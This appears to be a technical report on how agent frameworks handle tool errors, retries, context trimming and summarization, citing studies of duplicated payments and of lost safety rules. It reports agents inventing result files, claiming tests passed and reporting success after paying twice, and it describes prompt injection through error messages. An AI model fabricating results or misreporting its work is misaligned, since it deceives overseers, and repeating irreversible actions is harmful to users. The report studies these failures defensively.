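Woo and colleagues also came closer to measuring safety in a small test of Qwen Code, a coding agent. In each of six tasks, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. In one condition, the service refused every request with a message that access required a token, so any data in a result file had to be invented.

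With the ordinary error text, Qwen3-8B reported the access problem in four of its six runs, sent an average of 7.7 requests to the service, and wrote a file of invented results in two runs. Qwen3-32B reported the problem in three runs, sent an average of 3.8 requests, and wrote a file of invented results in three runs. With the added message, both models reported the problem in every run, sent one request per run, and never wrote a file.

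The seven reports made without the added message are weaker than the total suggests, because they were counted by keyword. When the researchers read the final messages, they found that one of the seven claimed the tests had passed and another only listed possible causes. Two more described the error but left the invented file in place. Only three of the 12 endings were therefore satisfactory.

Twelve runs per condition are too few for a reliable rate, and the test covers one agent and two open models. The task probably matters too. In the invented scenarios, where the agent could complete the task with a sentence to the user, a search of 3,261 replies to unrecoverable errors found only two made-up values. An agent seems more likely to make something up when its job isn't finished until a file exists. LangGraph's stricter default might not have stopped these runs, since the refusal appeared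 in the output of a shell command, which a tool can return as a normal result.

### Return the error or stop the run?

The case for returning the error to the agent is strong when the arguments are invalid. In *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, fredericbarthelet (2025) argued that models can then correct themselves "without human intervention". The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has accepted this proposal. Google Cloud says more broadly in its documentation that many tool errors are a normal part of an agent's work, and that showing each one to the user as a hard failure could mislead. The gains can be large. In the first study by Woo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B completed none of the tasks when it received a transient error in its plain form, and 92% when the error came with the note and guidance.

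One advantage of stopping is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It doesn't necessarily keep a person informed, though it is often said to, because the exception goes to the program that started the run. If that program only writes the exception to a log, the customer at the refund desk just stops getting replies. Somebody has to make sure that a person is told about the stop. IBM's agent platform has a setting that does this by showing the user an error message and then ending the workflow.

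An agent can also stop too soon. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) included 175 cases in which the agent should take no action, but only after checking the facts that rule the action out. The ten combinations of model and harness tested succeeded in 34.3% to 72.6% of these cases. Giving up before finishing the checks counted as a failure. By that standard, a refund agent that quits at the first "booking not found" has handled the customer badly, even though it protected the airline's money, because a search by name might have settled the claim.

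Trying to recover from a permission denial is of little use, because the agent can't grant itself access. The Qwen Code runs show what can happen when the model chooses the next step, so a denial is the best candidate for a stop enforced in code, with a message to someone who can act on it. After an ambiguous error, the agent needs to be able to investigate, preferably with read-only tools. A developer can also both return an error to the agent and notify a person. In the CrewAI forum thread *How to deal with failing tasks?*, one user suggests catching the error inside the tool, telling the model plainly that the lookup failed, and logging the details for a human to check.

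### Error text comes from outside

An error message is often written by whoever runs the service that failed. When a framework returns that message to the model, it adds outside content to the context window, just as a web page or a customer's email would. Someone who controls the service could put instructions in the message, an attack known as prompt injection. Error messages are convenient for this attack because the model already uses them to decide what to do next.

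Where the framework puts the text may affect the risk. The most successful form in the experiments repeats the error in a user message, and models generally give the user's words more authority than a tool's output. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this, but didn't test it. First-person messages like the one on the CrewAI forum raise a related concern. In an experiment on maths and logic that Woo and colleagues cite, models were 23 to 93 points less likely to flag a wrong claim when it appeared in their own thoughts than when it appeared elsewhere.

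LangChain advises developers to give the model the type of the exception rather than its full message, because the message may contain sensitive details. This would also keep out most instructions planted by an attacker, but it would remove useful information too, such as which field was empty or where a file had moved. Developers can avoid some of this loss by writing a fixed set of messages for the tool to choose from, such as "the payment system denied permission", to replace the payment system's own wording.

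## What happens when a failed action is tried again?

At the refund desk, a retry after a timeout can complete the refund or pay the customer twice. Any of several software layers can retry the request before the refunder's model receives any error text.

### Where a retry can start

A retry can start at any of five layers:

- The model client, the library that sends text to the model provider, can resend a request that the provider rejected or didn't answer.
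- The tool, or a library inside it, can resend its request to an outside service such as a payment system.
- The framework can run a whole step again. In LangGraph, the step is a node.
- The framework, or the program that started the run, can restart the whole task.
- The agent can request the same tool call again after its model has received the error.

Retries of model calls are common and fairly safe. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, OpenAI's Python library by default resends a request up to twice after a connection error, timeout, rate limit or server error. Software can't have acted on a reply that never arrived, so resending the request may cost money but can't duplicate an action such as a refund.

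The frameworks build on clients like this one. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.models.openai* lists the number of retries for AutoGen's OpenAI client as optional and gives no default, so the library's own default of two probably applies. AG2's *OpenAIClient* takes its default from a constant in the code. LangChain's *Dealing with API Errors*, an older page for the JavaScript library, gives a default of six. LangChain also has an add-on that puts a second retry loop for failed model calls around the client's own.

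### The defaults for actions

LangGraph retries a failed node only if the developer attaches a retry policy. An empty policy allows three attempts, including the first. LangGraph waits about half a second before the second attempt and doubles the wait before the third.

Python's default policy for errors from common web libraries suits lookups better than payments. It retries only after errors with codes from 500 up, which report a fault on the server, but a server can send code 500 after it has already made the payment. The policy doesn't retry after code 429, "too many requests", although a service that sends it has normally refused the request without acting on it. The JavaScript policy retries after both. In either language, a node that exceeds its time limit also gets another attempt, even though the payment may already have gone through.

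A retry runs the entire node again. LangChain gives the example of a payment that succeeds just before the process crashes, so the second attempt makes the payment again. The same thing can happen without a crash. Suppose one node refunds a flight and then emails a confirmation. If the mail server returns code 500, LangGraph runs the node again and the refund goes out twice. LangGraph discards the failed attempt's changes to the shared state, but this does not reverse any payment already made.

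The same retry policy can behave differently across releases because it reacts only to exceptions that leave the node, and ToolNode's default for tool errors has changed. Under the current default, if a call fails while the tool is running, the exception leaves the node and a policy on that node makes the framework repeat the call. Under the older default, no exception left the node, so any retry came from the agent.

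CrewAI's max_retry_limit defaults to 2, but its documentation doesn't specify what CrewAI repeats. A sample agent in CrewAI's *Agents* guide lowers the limit to 1 with the comment "Fail fast on context issues". This suggests that an overlong conversation counts as an error and that the retry covers more than one tool call. If CrewAI restarts the whole task, the agent may redo payments that succeeded long before the error. A developer can test whether it does by giving an agent one tool that logs each call and another that always fails.

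In AutoGen, the standard assistant returns a caught tool error as text, so an agent would normally make any second attempt on a later turn. The retry setting on AutoGen's OpenAI client applies only to model calls. Ruling out automatic retries of tools or whole tasks would require checking the source code of the release in use.

### How retries multiply

A layer that allows *r* retries can make *r* + 1 attempts. Each attempt at an outer layer can set off a full round of attempts at the layer inside it, so the maximum for three layers is

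(*r*₁ + 1) × (*r*₂ + 1) × (*r*₃ + 1).

Retries at different layers multiply. At the refund desk, a payment library inside the tool might send the request three times and then raise an error. LangGraph then runs the node twice more, bringing the total to nine requests. If the program that started the run also restarts the case twice, the payment system can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one refund. An agent that asks for the refund twice more each time its model receives an error would raise the maximum to 81.

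These counts are upper limits. The total reaches 27 only if every attempt ends in an error that the next layer treats as retryable. Retries by the model client don't belong in this multiplication because they repeat model calls, not payments. LangGraph's three attempts are equivalent to CrewAI's two retries, since LangGraph's setting includes the first attempt.

Nine requests by the library and the node can appear in the conversation as a single tool call with a single error. The other eight requests are then missing from the model's context and from a researcher's count of tool calls in the transcript.

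### An error after a success

An action is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. A refund can be either, because a payment system may tie each refund to the original charge and refuse a second one, or it may send the money again.

The distinction matters most after an ambiguous failure, in which the agent receives an error and can't tell whether the action succeeded. After a timeout, for example, the request may never have reached the service, or the service may have acted on it but its reply never reached the agent.

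In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in a sandbox of simulated apps. They told it to send $200 through the payment app Venmo to each of eight coworkers and then email them. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the agent received a server error (code 500). In one run, the agent checked its payments, found the $200 to Alex and went on to the other seven coworkers. In another, it paid Alex again without checking. The extra $200 emptied the Venmo balance, and the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card.

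Here is what Alex receives under each response:

| When the error came | Retry at once | Stop and report | Check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment went through | $200 | Nothing | $200 |
| After the payment went through | $400 | $200 | $200 |

If the agent stops, it won't pay Alex twice, but it may leave the task undone. If it retries immediately, it completes the task but risks paying twice. Only checking gives the right result whether or not the first payment went through, provided the agent can see the true state of the account.

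Both of Sonnet 5's runs passed all 11 requirements of the task's own test, even though one of them paid Alex twice and cost the user an extra $200. The test checked who got paid and whether each payment was $200, and the second payment to Alex met both conditions.

Lia and Dipta planted errors like this in 609 tasks and ran them with 16 models. In 53.8% of runs, the agent either resent a write (an action that changes something) that had already gone through, or failed to resend one that hadn't. This figure overstates the damage, because the app often refused the repeat. The write took effect twice in 41.3% of those runs, or about 22% of all runs with the planted error. About a fifth of the runs with a duplicated write still passed the task's own test.

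Results varied widely by model, with Claude Fable 5.1 mishandling the error in 11.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 77.5%. On average, agents mishandled it more often when money or credentials were at stake (53.5% of runs) than when the action was reversible (43.6%). The agents made these retries themselves; the harness repeated only failed model calls.

### Checking before the retry

Software can also do the checking, so that the result depends less on the model. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put a wrapper around an agent's tools. After an ambiguous failure, the wrapper looks up whether the action took effect and repeats the call only if it did not. It allows one retry per action.

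They tested it with a Gemini Flash-Lite model in a LangGraph loop. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulated services produced timeouts, delayed updates, half-finished actions and conflicts at three levels. For example, the probability of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%. The table shows the percentage of runs with a duplicate action, and each figure is based on 25 runs.

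| Task and method | Low faults | Medium faults | High faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, retry without checking | 20 | 44 | 72 |
| Customer, check first | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Invoice, retry without checking | 32 | 52 | 76 |
| Invoice, check first | 0 | 16 | 20 |

The differences are large, but with so few runs, two of the six just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper at one point calls all six significant, but its table gives p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at the low and medium fault levels. The invoice task again shows that a high success rate can hide duplicated actions. At the high fault level, the agent without the wrapper completed the task in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%.

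The comparison is also less fair to the first agent than it looks. The researchers instructed that agent to retry failed calls directly, without checking, and to leave out idempotency keys (labels that let a service recognize a repeat). The agent made these retries itself, while the wrapper made them in the other condition. The agent's retries therefore don't show what the model would have done without those instructions. They also don't measure a LangGraph default, since LangGraph supplied only the loop.

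In a smaller test, Mansoor and colleagues ran a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried. It produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, against 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the agent that retried blindly. It also completed more tasks than the full wrapper, about 80% against 72%. The services can fail again on each retry, so most of the benefit in this test seems to come from withholding retries. The differences between the two wrappers are small enough that another set of runs might reverse their order.

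### Model, harness or service?

The same wrapper might do little for a model that already checks. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) compared the effects of the model, the harness and the tool contract. The contract is what a service accepts and guarantees, such as whether it recognizes a repeated request and whether the agent can look up the result afterwards. The study covered nine models, three commercial or open agent harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) and a minimal one, in 25,930 runs on simulated services. The grader counted every action the services carried out, including those the agent later undid.

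When a service completed an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. The stronger models nearly always checked before trying again. After a misleading server error, the duplicate rates were higher, at 8% for the stronger models and 47% for the weaker ones. All the instructions asked the models to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate for faults that a check can resolve rose from 12% to 22%, mostly among the weaker models.

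For these faults, which an immediate check can resolve, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's statistical analysis could explain, and differences between contracts accounted for 30%. For faults that an immediate check can't resolve, such as a request that the service is still processing, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. In a separate comparison, the harness accounted for 3% of the explained variation in the first group and 0% in the second.

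The harness may still matter, because Li gave all the harnesses the same added instructions and restricted them to the sandbox's tools, which removed some of their differences, and none of them was AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph. In another part of the study, changing one harness setting did affect the results. Li added a layer that, like common client libraries, automatically retried requests up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate-limit refusals, without telling the model. The share of runs that completed the task with no duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.

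| Model | No automatic retries (%) | Automatic retries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 51 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59 | 48 |

The retries in the first column were the agents' own, while in the second, the added layer had often duplicated the action before the model received anything to check. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 20 points to 3, so researchers testing with this layer would have concluded that the choice of model hardly matters. This kind of retry is a serious hidden default, even though Li found almost no difference between whole harnesses.

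Automatic retries did no such damage when Li limited them to code 429 and to code 503 with a request to try again later. In these tests, both refusals meant the service hadn't acted. Success rates for all four models stayed within a point of those in the first column. LangGraph's default policy is much broader, since it also retries after code 500 and timeouts.

### When careful checking fails

Checking whether an action succeeded can give the wrong answer if the service is still processing the request. In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the new one and published it again. The original request then went through, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, which left two posts. Li calls this a late commit. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of such runs.

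More careful checking can't prevent duplicate actions in every case. Suppose a request times out and the service doesn't recognize repeats. In one case, the request was lost, so an agent that always finishes its task must send it again within some time *T*. In the other case, the service carries out the original request after a delay *δ*. Let *λ* be the time before a completed action becomes visible to the agent. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same thing in both cases until after it has sent the second request. It therefore sends that request in both cases, and in the second case the service carries out the action twice.

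Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long the service might take. When every late request took 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking succeeded without duplicates 99% of the time, compared with 43% for a 60-second wait. Li then varied the delay for late requests between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting a full hour before checking raised success to only 84%, and the average run took about 50 minutes. By comparison, LangGraph's default policy retries about half a second after the first attempt fails.

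The agents' own waits didn't prevent duplicates either. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request produced one. Most had waited as long as the service's documentation gives for updating its listings, but that doesn't include the time needed to finish a request.

Agents sometimes did better when they could not look up past actions. Among the strongest models, duplicates followed 13% of the faults on a service that did not list past actions, compared with 28% to 31% on services that did. Without a list, the agents usually asked a human operator. This supports asking a person more often, but Li's simulated operator had access to the true outcome and answered after 15 minutes, long after a 90-second request had finished.

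### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the client attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first instead of acting again. The client can then retry without knowing whether the first request succeeded. If the original request arrives after the retry, the service still acts only once, because both requests carry the same key.

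Li tested this by changing the simulated services so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key. Some runs also had a guard, a software layer that attached keys automatically and checked before any repeat. The table gives the percentage of runs with a duplicate, across four models.

| What went wrong | Few keys, no guard | Few keys, guard | Keys everywhere, no guard | Keys everywhere, guard |
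|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the action | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Server error after the action | 21 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Half of a batch completed | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action still in progress | 61 | 68 | 9 | 7 |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74 | 74 | 7 | 0 |

The guard fixed the problems that a check can fix, but only keys made much difference to the last two. In the last row, neither the framework nor the agent retried anything. The agent received a normal success message, so it had no reason to check. Only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate.

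Without prompting from the guard, agents attached a key in 98% of runs when every service accepted one. To prevent duplicates, they had to reuse the same key when they retried. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. When the first request had no key, 68% of the repeats produced duplicates. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries produced duplicates.

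If a LangGraph node generates a random key to identify a payment, makes the payment and then crashes, the key is lost with the rest of the node's work. The retry generates another key, so the payment system treats the request as new and may process the payment twice. LangChain recommends deriving the key from something already saved, such as an order number, or saving a random key in an earlier node.

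Mansoor and colleagues build each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. In a team of agents, the same refund therefore gets a different key if the refunder hands the case to a second agent, or if someone restarts it an hour later. They didn't test this, but a key based on the customer's claim would stay the same. It would still have to distinguish between two legitimate refunds, or the second customer wouldn't be paid.

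Many services don't accept keys. For those, LangChain advises moving the action out of any node that LangGraph might retry, and treating a missing reply as an unknown result rather than a failure. Messages to the model also shouldn't overstate what the software can do. Li's guard sent the model a message saying that the guard would check before any identical retry. With that message, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator in 3% of late-commit runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.

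A person reading the agent's final report would rarely have noticed the duplicate action. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

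## What does each agent get to see of the conversation?

An agent that issues refunds can avoid paying twice only if its model receives some record of the first payment. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the framework has to assemble the text again for every call. The framework therefore determines how much of the earlier conversation and which of the other agents' messages to include, and what happens when the text exceeds the context window.

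### When the history no longer fits

If a request is too long, the model provider normally rejects it, and the run ends unless other code handles the error. Truncation and summarization keep the run going, but the agent then works from a partial record.

| Framework | Default | Options |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen (0.4 and later) | Send the full history until a call fails | Keep the last messages, keep the first and last messages, or set a token limit |
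| CrewAI | Summarize and continue | Stop with an error |
| LangGraph | Send whatever the developer's code takes from the shared state | Add a trimming or summarizing component |

Microsoft calls AutoGen's default context "unbounded", but it can still leave things out. Version 0.4.6 removes images from the conversation if the model can't process them. If a customer proves their identity with a photo of a passport, a refund agent with a text-only model never receives the photo.

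CrewAI's respect_context_window setting is on by default. When a conversation grows too long, CrewAI logs a warning, summarizes the history and continues the task. CrewAI says the summary retains "key information", but recommends turning the setting off for legal, medical and financial work, where losing details is unacceptable. The same advice arguably applies to a refund desk. The detailed logging that CrewAI recommends for watching this process is off by default, so a researcher could easily miss that some runs continued from a summary.

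CrewAI also keeps its own list of context window sizes, which can be wrong. According to CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026), a release on September 9 corrected the figure for GPT-4o mini from 200,000 tokens to 128,000. Another release changed the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to one million. If CrewAI uses these figures to decide when or how to summarize, an update could change what the same crew loses from the conversation, even with the same model.

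LangGraph can lose history even when the conversation is well below the limit. Its shared state consists of named fields, and LangChain explains that a new value for a field replaces the old one unless the developer specifies another way to combine them. If a developer stores the conversation in an ordinary list, the next update that contains only new messages erases the earlier ones. LangGraph's ready-made message field keeps the earlier messages and appends the new ones.

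LangChain's summarizing add-on works on that message list. According to a reply in the LangChain forum thread *Summarization Middleware*, the add-on reads neither the system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions, nor the tool descriptions. It therefore can't summarize those instructions away, but it may underestimate the length of the request. If the developer sets it to act just below the model's limit, the instructions and tool descriptions could push the request over the limit before the add-on summarizes anything.

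### A safety rule in message 1

Suppose an AutoGen refund agent keeps only the last ten messages. The first message is an instruction to refund flight 507811 only after the customer proves their identity. The customer has no proof and argues. The history grows by two messages between model calls, the agent's reply and the customer's answer.

| Model call | Messages in the history | Messages sent to the model | Rule included? |
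|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 1 to 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 9 | 1 to 9 | Yes |
| 6 | 11 | 2 to 11 | No |

The rule disappears on the sixth call. In general, if the history grows by *a* messages between calls, it contains 1 + *a*(*k* − 1) messages at call *k*, and a buffer of *n* messages drops the first one once that number exceeds *n*. If another agent also speaks in each round, *a* is 3 and the rule disappears on the fifth call.

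In this dispute, the refunder's own refusals are still in the buffer, and the model may infer from them that it needs proof of identity. If the refunder had used those calls to look up bookings instead, the rule would disappear at the same point, because a tool request and its result also add two messages per call. But the remaining messages might never mention identity, so the model would have less evidence of the rule.

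An example in Microsoft's code shows how a two-message buffer affects an agent. The user asks for two cities in North America, then mentions a favourite colour, then asks, "Did I ask you any question?" The agent replies that the user didn't. By then, its model has only the new question and the agent's reply about the colour. AutoGen adds no notice that earlier messages are missing.

The model always sees a rule in the system message, however short the buffer is, because AutoGen stores the system message outside the buffer and puts it at the start of every model call. If the developer doesn't write a system message, AutoGen supplies a default with no safety rules, which tells the model to solve tasks with its tools and reply with TERMINATE when finished.

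Standing rules therefore belong in the system message, but a developer can't put facts there that emerge only during the run, such as a customer failing an identity check in message 3. Microsoft's *autogen_core.model_context* reference describes a buffer that keeps the beginning and end of a conversation. If it keeps the first message and the last nine, it preserves the rule in message 1 but drops the failed check by the seventh call. It is safer to record the check's result outside the conversation and have the refund tool read it before paying.

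OpenAI recommends dropping old messages for jobs such as updating customer records, where recent steps matter most, partly because the results are predictable and easy to test. A refund is that kind of job, but the identity rule may be the oldest message in the conversation. Predictability still helps, because a tester can calculate when a fixed buffer will drop a rule, whereas a model-written summary might keep the rule in one run and lose it in the next. OpenAI lists remembering constraints as an advantage of summaries, but researchers have measured summaries losing safety rules.

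### What crosses a handoff

Microsoft explains that each agent in an AutoGen Swarm team broadcasts its responses to the others. After a handoff, the refunder's model therefore receives the customer's own words and any earlier refusal. It also receives personal details it may not need, and any malicious instructions in messages to other agents.

However, each agent has its own system message, which the others don't see. If the identity rule is only in the refunder's instructions, the travel agent may promise the customer a refund without an identity check. The refunder's model then receives both its own rule and the travel agent's promise, which contradicts it.

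By default, the other agents also get less information about a tool call than the agent that made it. In version 0.4.6, AutoGen passes on the result without the tool's name or arguments. A result of "Flight 507811 refunded" identifies the flight, but if the tool returned only "OK", the travel agent's model couldn't determine which flight the refund was for. If the refunder's model requests the refund and the handoff in the same reply, AutoGen includes the full tool call in the handoff. The information the next agent receives about a refund can therefore depend on how the previous agent's model grouped its requests.

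CrewAI's delegation tool passes much less. According to CrewAI's *Collaboration* guide, it takes the task, the context and the coworker's name as text. The delegating agent's model writes all three. If it writes only "Refund flight 507811, the customer has waited a week", the coworker doesn't learn that the customer has failed an identity check.

Even without delegation, crews pass information between tasks. Real Python's *Coordinating Teams of AI Agents with CrewAI in Python* explains that a sequential crew automatically gives one agent's output to the next, and that developers can choose which outputs each task receives. An output can omit how the agent reached it, so a checker may also need access to the payment records.

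A narrow handoff is easier to audit. Sawers, in *How context travels in a multi agent world*, quotes Microsoft's argument that debugging then "reduces to inspecting the input message". A narrow handoff also exposes the agent to less private information and fewer planted instructions, unless the delegating model copies them into the context. But an omission can change the task, as in one safety evaluation where delegation dropped part of the question.

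LangGraph supports both approaches. By default, each node receives the shared state, but a function called Send can give a node its own input. If a customer claims refunds for three flights, the developer's code can use Send to run three copies of the refunder in parallel. Each copy receives only what the code passes to it. If the code leaves out the identity check, it does so on every run, which makes the mistake easier to find than an occasional omission by CrewAI's delegating model.

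### What carries over to the next run

An AutoGen agent keeps its message history after a run ends, so Microsoft instructs developers to send only new messages when they use the same agent again. A tester who runs 100 customer conversations through one agent without resetting it therefore includes the first 99 in the last run, if they fit in the context window. One customer's proof of identity might then influence how the agent treats the next customer. The runs are no longer independent, and their order can affect the harm rate.

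AutoGen's separate memory store is off by default. LangGraph saves a conversation for later only if the developer attaches a checkpointer. In CrewAI, memory is off by default for crews but built into Flows, a feature for scripting workflows in code. Even in Flows, CrewAI's *Memory* guide shows the developer's code calling functions to save and retrieve information.

When a developer turns on memory for a crew, CrewAI automatically extracts facts from each task's output and stores them. Before each task, it adds relevant memories to the agent's prompt. All agents in the crew share these memories unless the developer gives an agent its own. If one agent mistakenly states that a customer passed the identity check, CrewAI can therefore store that as a fact and later give it to other agents.

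CrewAI ranks memories using this formula:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ᵣ × 0.5^(age / half-life) + *w*ᵢ × importance

The three weights determine how much similarity to the query, recency and importance count. One of CrewAI's sample configurations, meant for reviewing recent project work, sets them to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with a half-life of seven days. With these settings, a safety rule saved 28 days ago scores about 0.53 even if it has perfect marks for similarity and importance, while a new memory with marks of just 0.2 for both scores 0.60. These are not the default weights, but they show that heavily weighting recency can rank an old rule below a barely relevant memory, so a rule that should always apply shouldn't depend on a memory search.

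### Does it matter how the history gets shorter?

Rule-based methods don't reword the conversation, but they aren't necessarily safer than a model-written summary. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) found that one rule-based method did much better than a summary, while another did no better.

The test case came from a coding session that was not designed to fail. The user asked why text copied from a terminal program contained stray spaces and line breaks. In its reasoning, the agent decided to fix this by intercepting the program's copy function. Before the agent wrote the code, the harness, Pi, shortened the conversation history. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

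The researchers restored the session to the moment before the history was shortened and ran it forward repeatedly with the model Qwen3.8-27B. They compared three methods:

- Pi's default has the model write a summary. The summarizing model receives the conversation without the agent's reasoning.
- pi-vcc, a popular extension, uses fixed rules to produce a digest. It includes the user's early requests, the files read or changed, and a recent part of the session.
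- TC, the researchers' own method, also uses fixed rules. It keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, but shortens tool calls and removes their outputs and the agent's reasoning.

With TC, the agent also gets a description of what is missing, a warning to check earlier claims, and instructions for searching the full history. The researchers tested one version without most of this guidance and another whose search couldn't return past reasoning. A run counted as keeping its direction if the agent's finished code intercepted the program's own copy function.

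| Method | Runs that kept their direction |
|---|---|
| Full history | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| TC | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| TC without guidance | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| TC without past reasoning | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Pi's summary | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 (34%) |

Woolford and Suzuki think TC did better largely because it preserved more of the agent's own words. All three methods removed the reasoning that contained the decision, so a test that only checked whether the decision was still in the context would have scored them equally. But TC kept a sentence in which the agent set out to check a connection that its plan depended on. The pi-vcc digest showed which files the agent had read, but not what it had concluded from them. This explanation is plausible, but TC differs from pi-vcc in several ways, and the experiment didn't test the retained text separately.

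The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell an agent that its history is incomplete. Removing TC's guidance lowered the success rate by 11 points, but this could be chance, since the test was too small to detect anything but a big drop. The guidance did change what the agents searched for. With it, eight of 37 searches were for earlier decisions or the design, compared with none of 37 without it. Six of those eight returned the original plan, and five of the agents adopted it at once and kept their direction. A notice is probably less useful if the agent can't search the missing messages. In AutoGen, a developer who adds a buffer would have to supply both the notice and the search tool.

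Pi's summaries also changed what the agents treated as established. Of the 35 summaries, 26 included the unqualified claim that the agent couldn't intercept the copy function, although the agent had already concluded that it could. Some agents then repeated the claim as their own finding, with phrases such as "I confirmed earlier". A similar mistake at a refund desk would be a summary that recorded an unfinished identity check as complete.

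For Qwen, the summary's claim had no clear link to whether the run succeeded. The pattern was starker with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. All 20 of its summaries described the investigation as finished, and none of those runs kept their direction, while 14 of 20 runs did with TC and no access to past reasoning. TC's advantage may not hold for every model. In an earlier study by the researchers, TC retained facts and commitments better than Pi's summary, but its lead shrank with GPT-6.1 Sol.

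The main weakness is that all of these results come from a single coding session. The researchers were also testing their own method, but they registered their predictions in advance and used scorers who didn't know which method had produced each result. The full-history runs used a slightly different model setup, though the researchers expected it to put those runs at a disadvantage. Most importantly for safety, the test measured whether an agent stuck to its plan, and a method that preserves good plans may also preserve harmful ones.

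The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of simple truncation, as in AutoGen's buffer, because pi-vcc and TC both select different kinds of content and rearrange or shorten them. Woolford and Suzuki cite a closer comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where hiding old tool outputs matched model-written summaries on cost and the share of problems solved. That method removes only tool outputs, so it would keep a safety rule in the user's first message, whereas AutoGen's ten-message buffer would drop the rule on the sixth call.

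## Do safety rules survive automatic summarization?

When a conversation gets too long, CrewAI by default has a model summarize it, and the agent continues from the summary. The summary may repeat a safety rule in full, weaken it or leave it out.

### One rule, before and after a summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still obey a rule after a summary has replaced the message that contained it. Each single-agent session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, given in ordinary conversation rather than in the protected system message. After a series of harmless tasks, the harness replaced the older messages with a short summary. The agent then received a request that the rule forbade, such as emailing a contract draft to an outside lawyer. The request contained all the details the agent needed, so the rule was its only reason to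 refuse. Without sending any real email, software checked the agent's tool call and recorded a violation if the call would have had the forbidden effect.

Seven models attempted nine such tasks, three times each. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent did what the rule forbade.

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After one summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
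| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

None of the 189 runs with the rule visible broke it, but 30% of runs did after one summary. The first column matters too, because most of the requests were ordinary ones that an agent would often carry out if nobody had forbidden them. On average, a summary moved the agents about two thirds of the way from full obedience to how they behaved without the rule. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after a summary than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the pending task look normal, but each figure comes from only 27 runs, so the gap could be chance. A larger test with five of the models confirmed the main effect, with violations rising by 37 points.

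These summaries were very short. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 30% figure therefore applies to very short summaries, and a harness that allows several hundred words would probably do better. Repeated summarizing also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds in a further test.

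### A lost rule or a long conversation?

Models can also become worse at following an instruction as the text around it grows, even when the instruction is still there. To find out whether that explained the violations, Chen compared three versions of the same situation with GLM-5.1:

- With the full conversation of about 5,900 tokens, including the rule, the agent never broke it.
- With a summary that left the rule out, the agent broke it in 60% of runs.
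- With the same summary and the rule put back, the agent never broke it.

The two summaries are almost the same length and differ only in whether they include the rule, so length can't explain the 60-point gap between them. The longest of the three texts also produced no violations. The test therefore shows that removing the rule is enough to cause violations. However, 5,900 tokens is tiny next to a million-token context window, so the test doesn't show that a model would still follow a rule in a very long, unshortened conversation.

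The 60% for GLM-5.1 contrasts with the main test, where it had no violations after summarization. In that test, GLM wrote its own summaries, which usually kept the rule. To separate summarizing from acting on the summary, Chen had three models write summaries for one another on the five tasks with organization-specific rules. Agents that worked from GLM's summaries broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs. GLM broke it in 53% of runs when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek.

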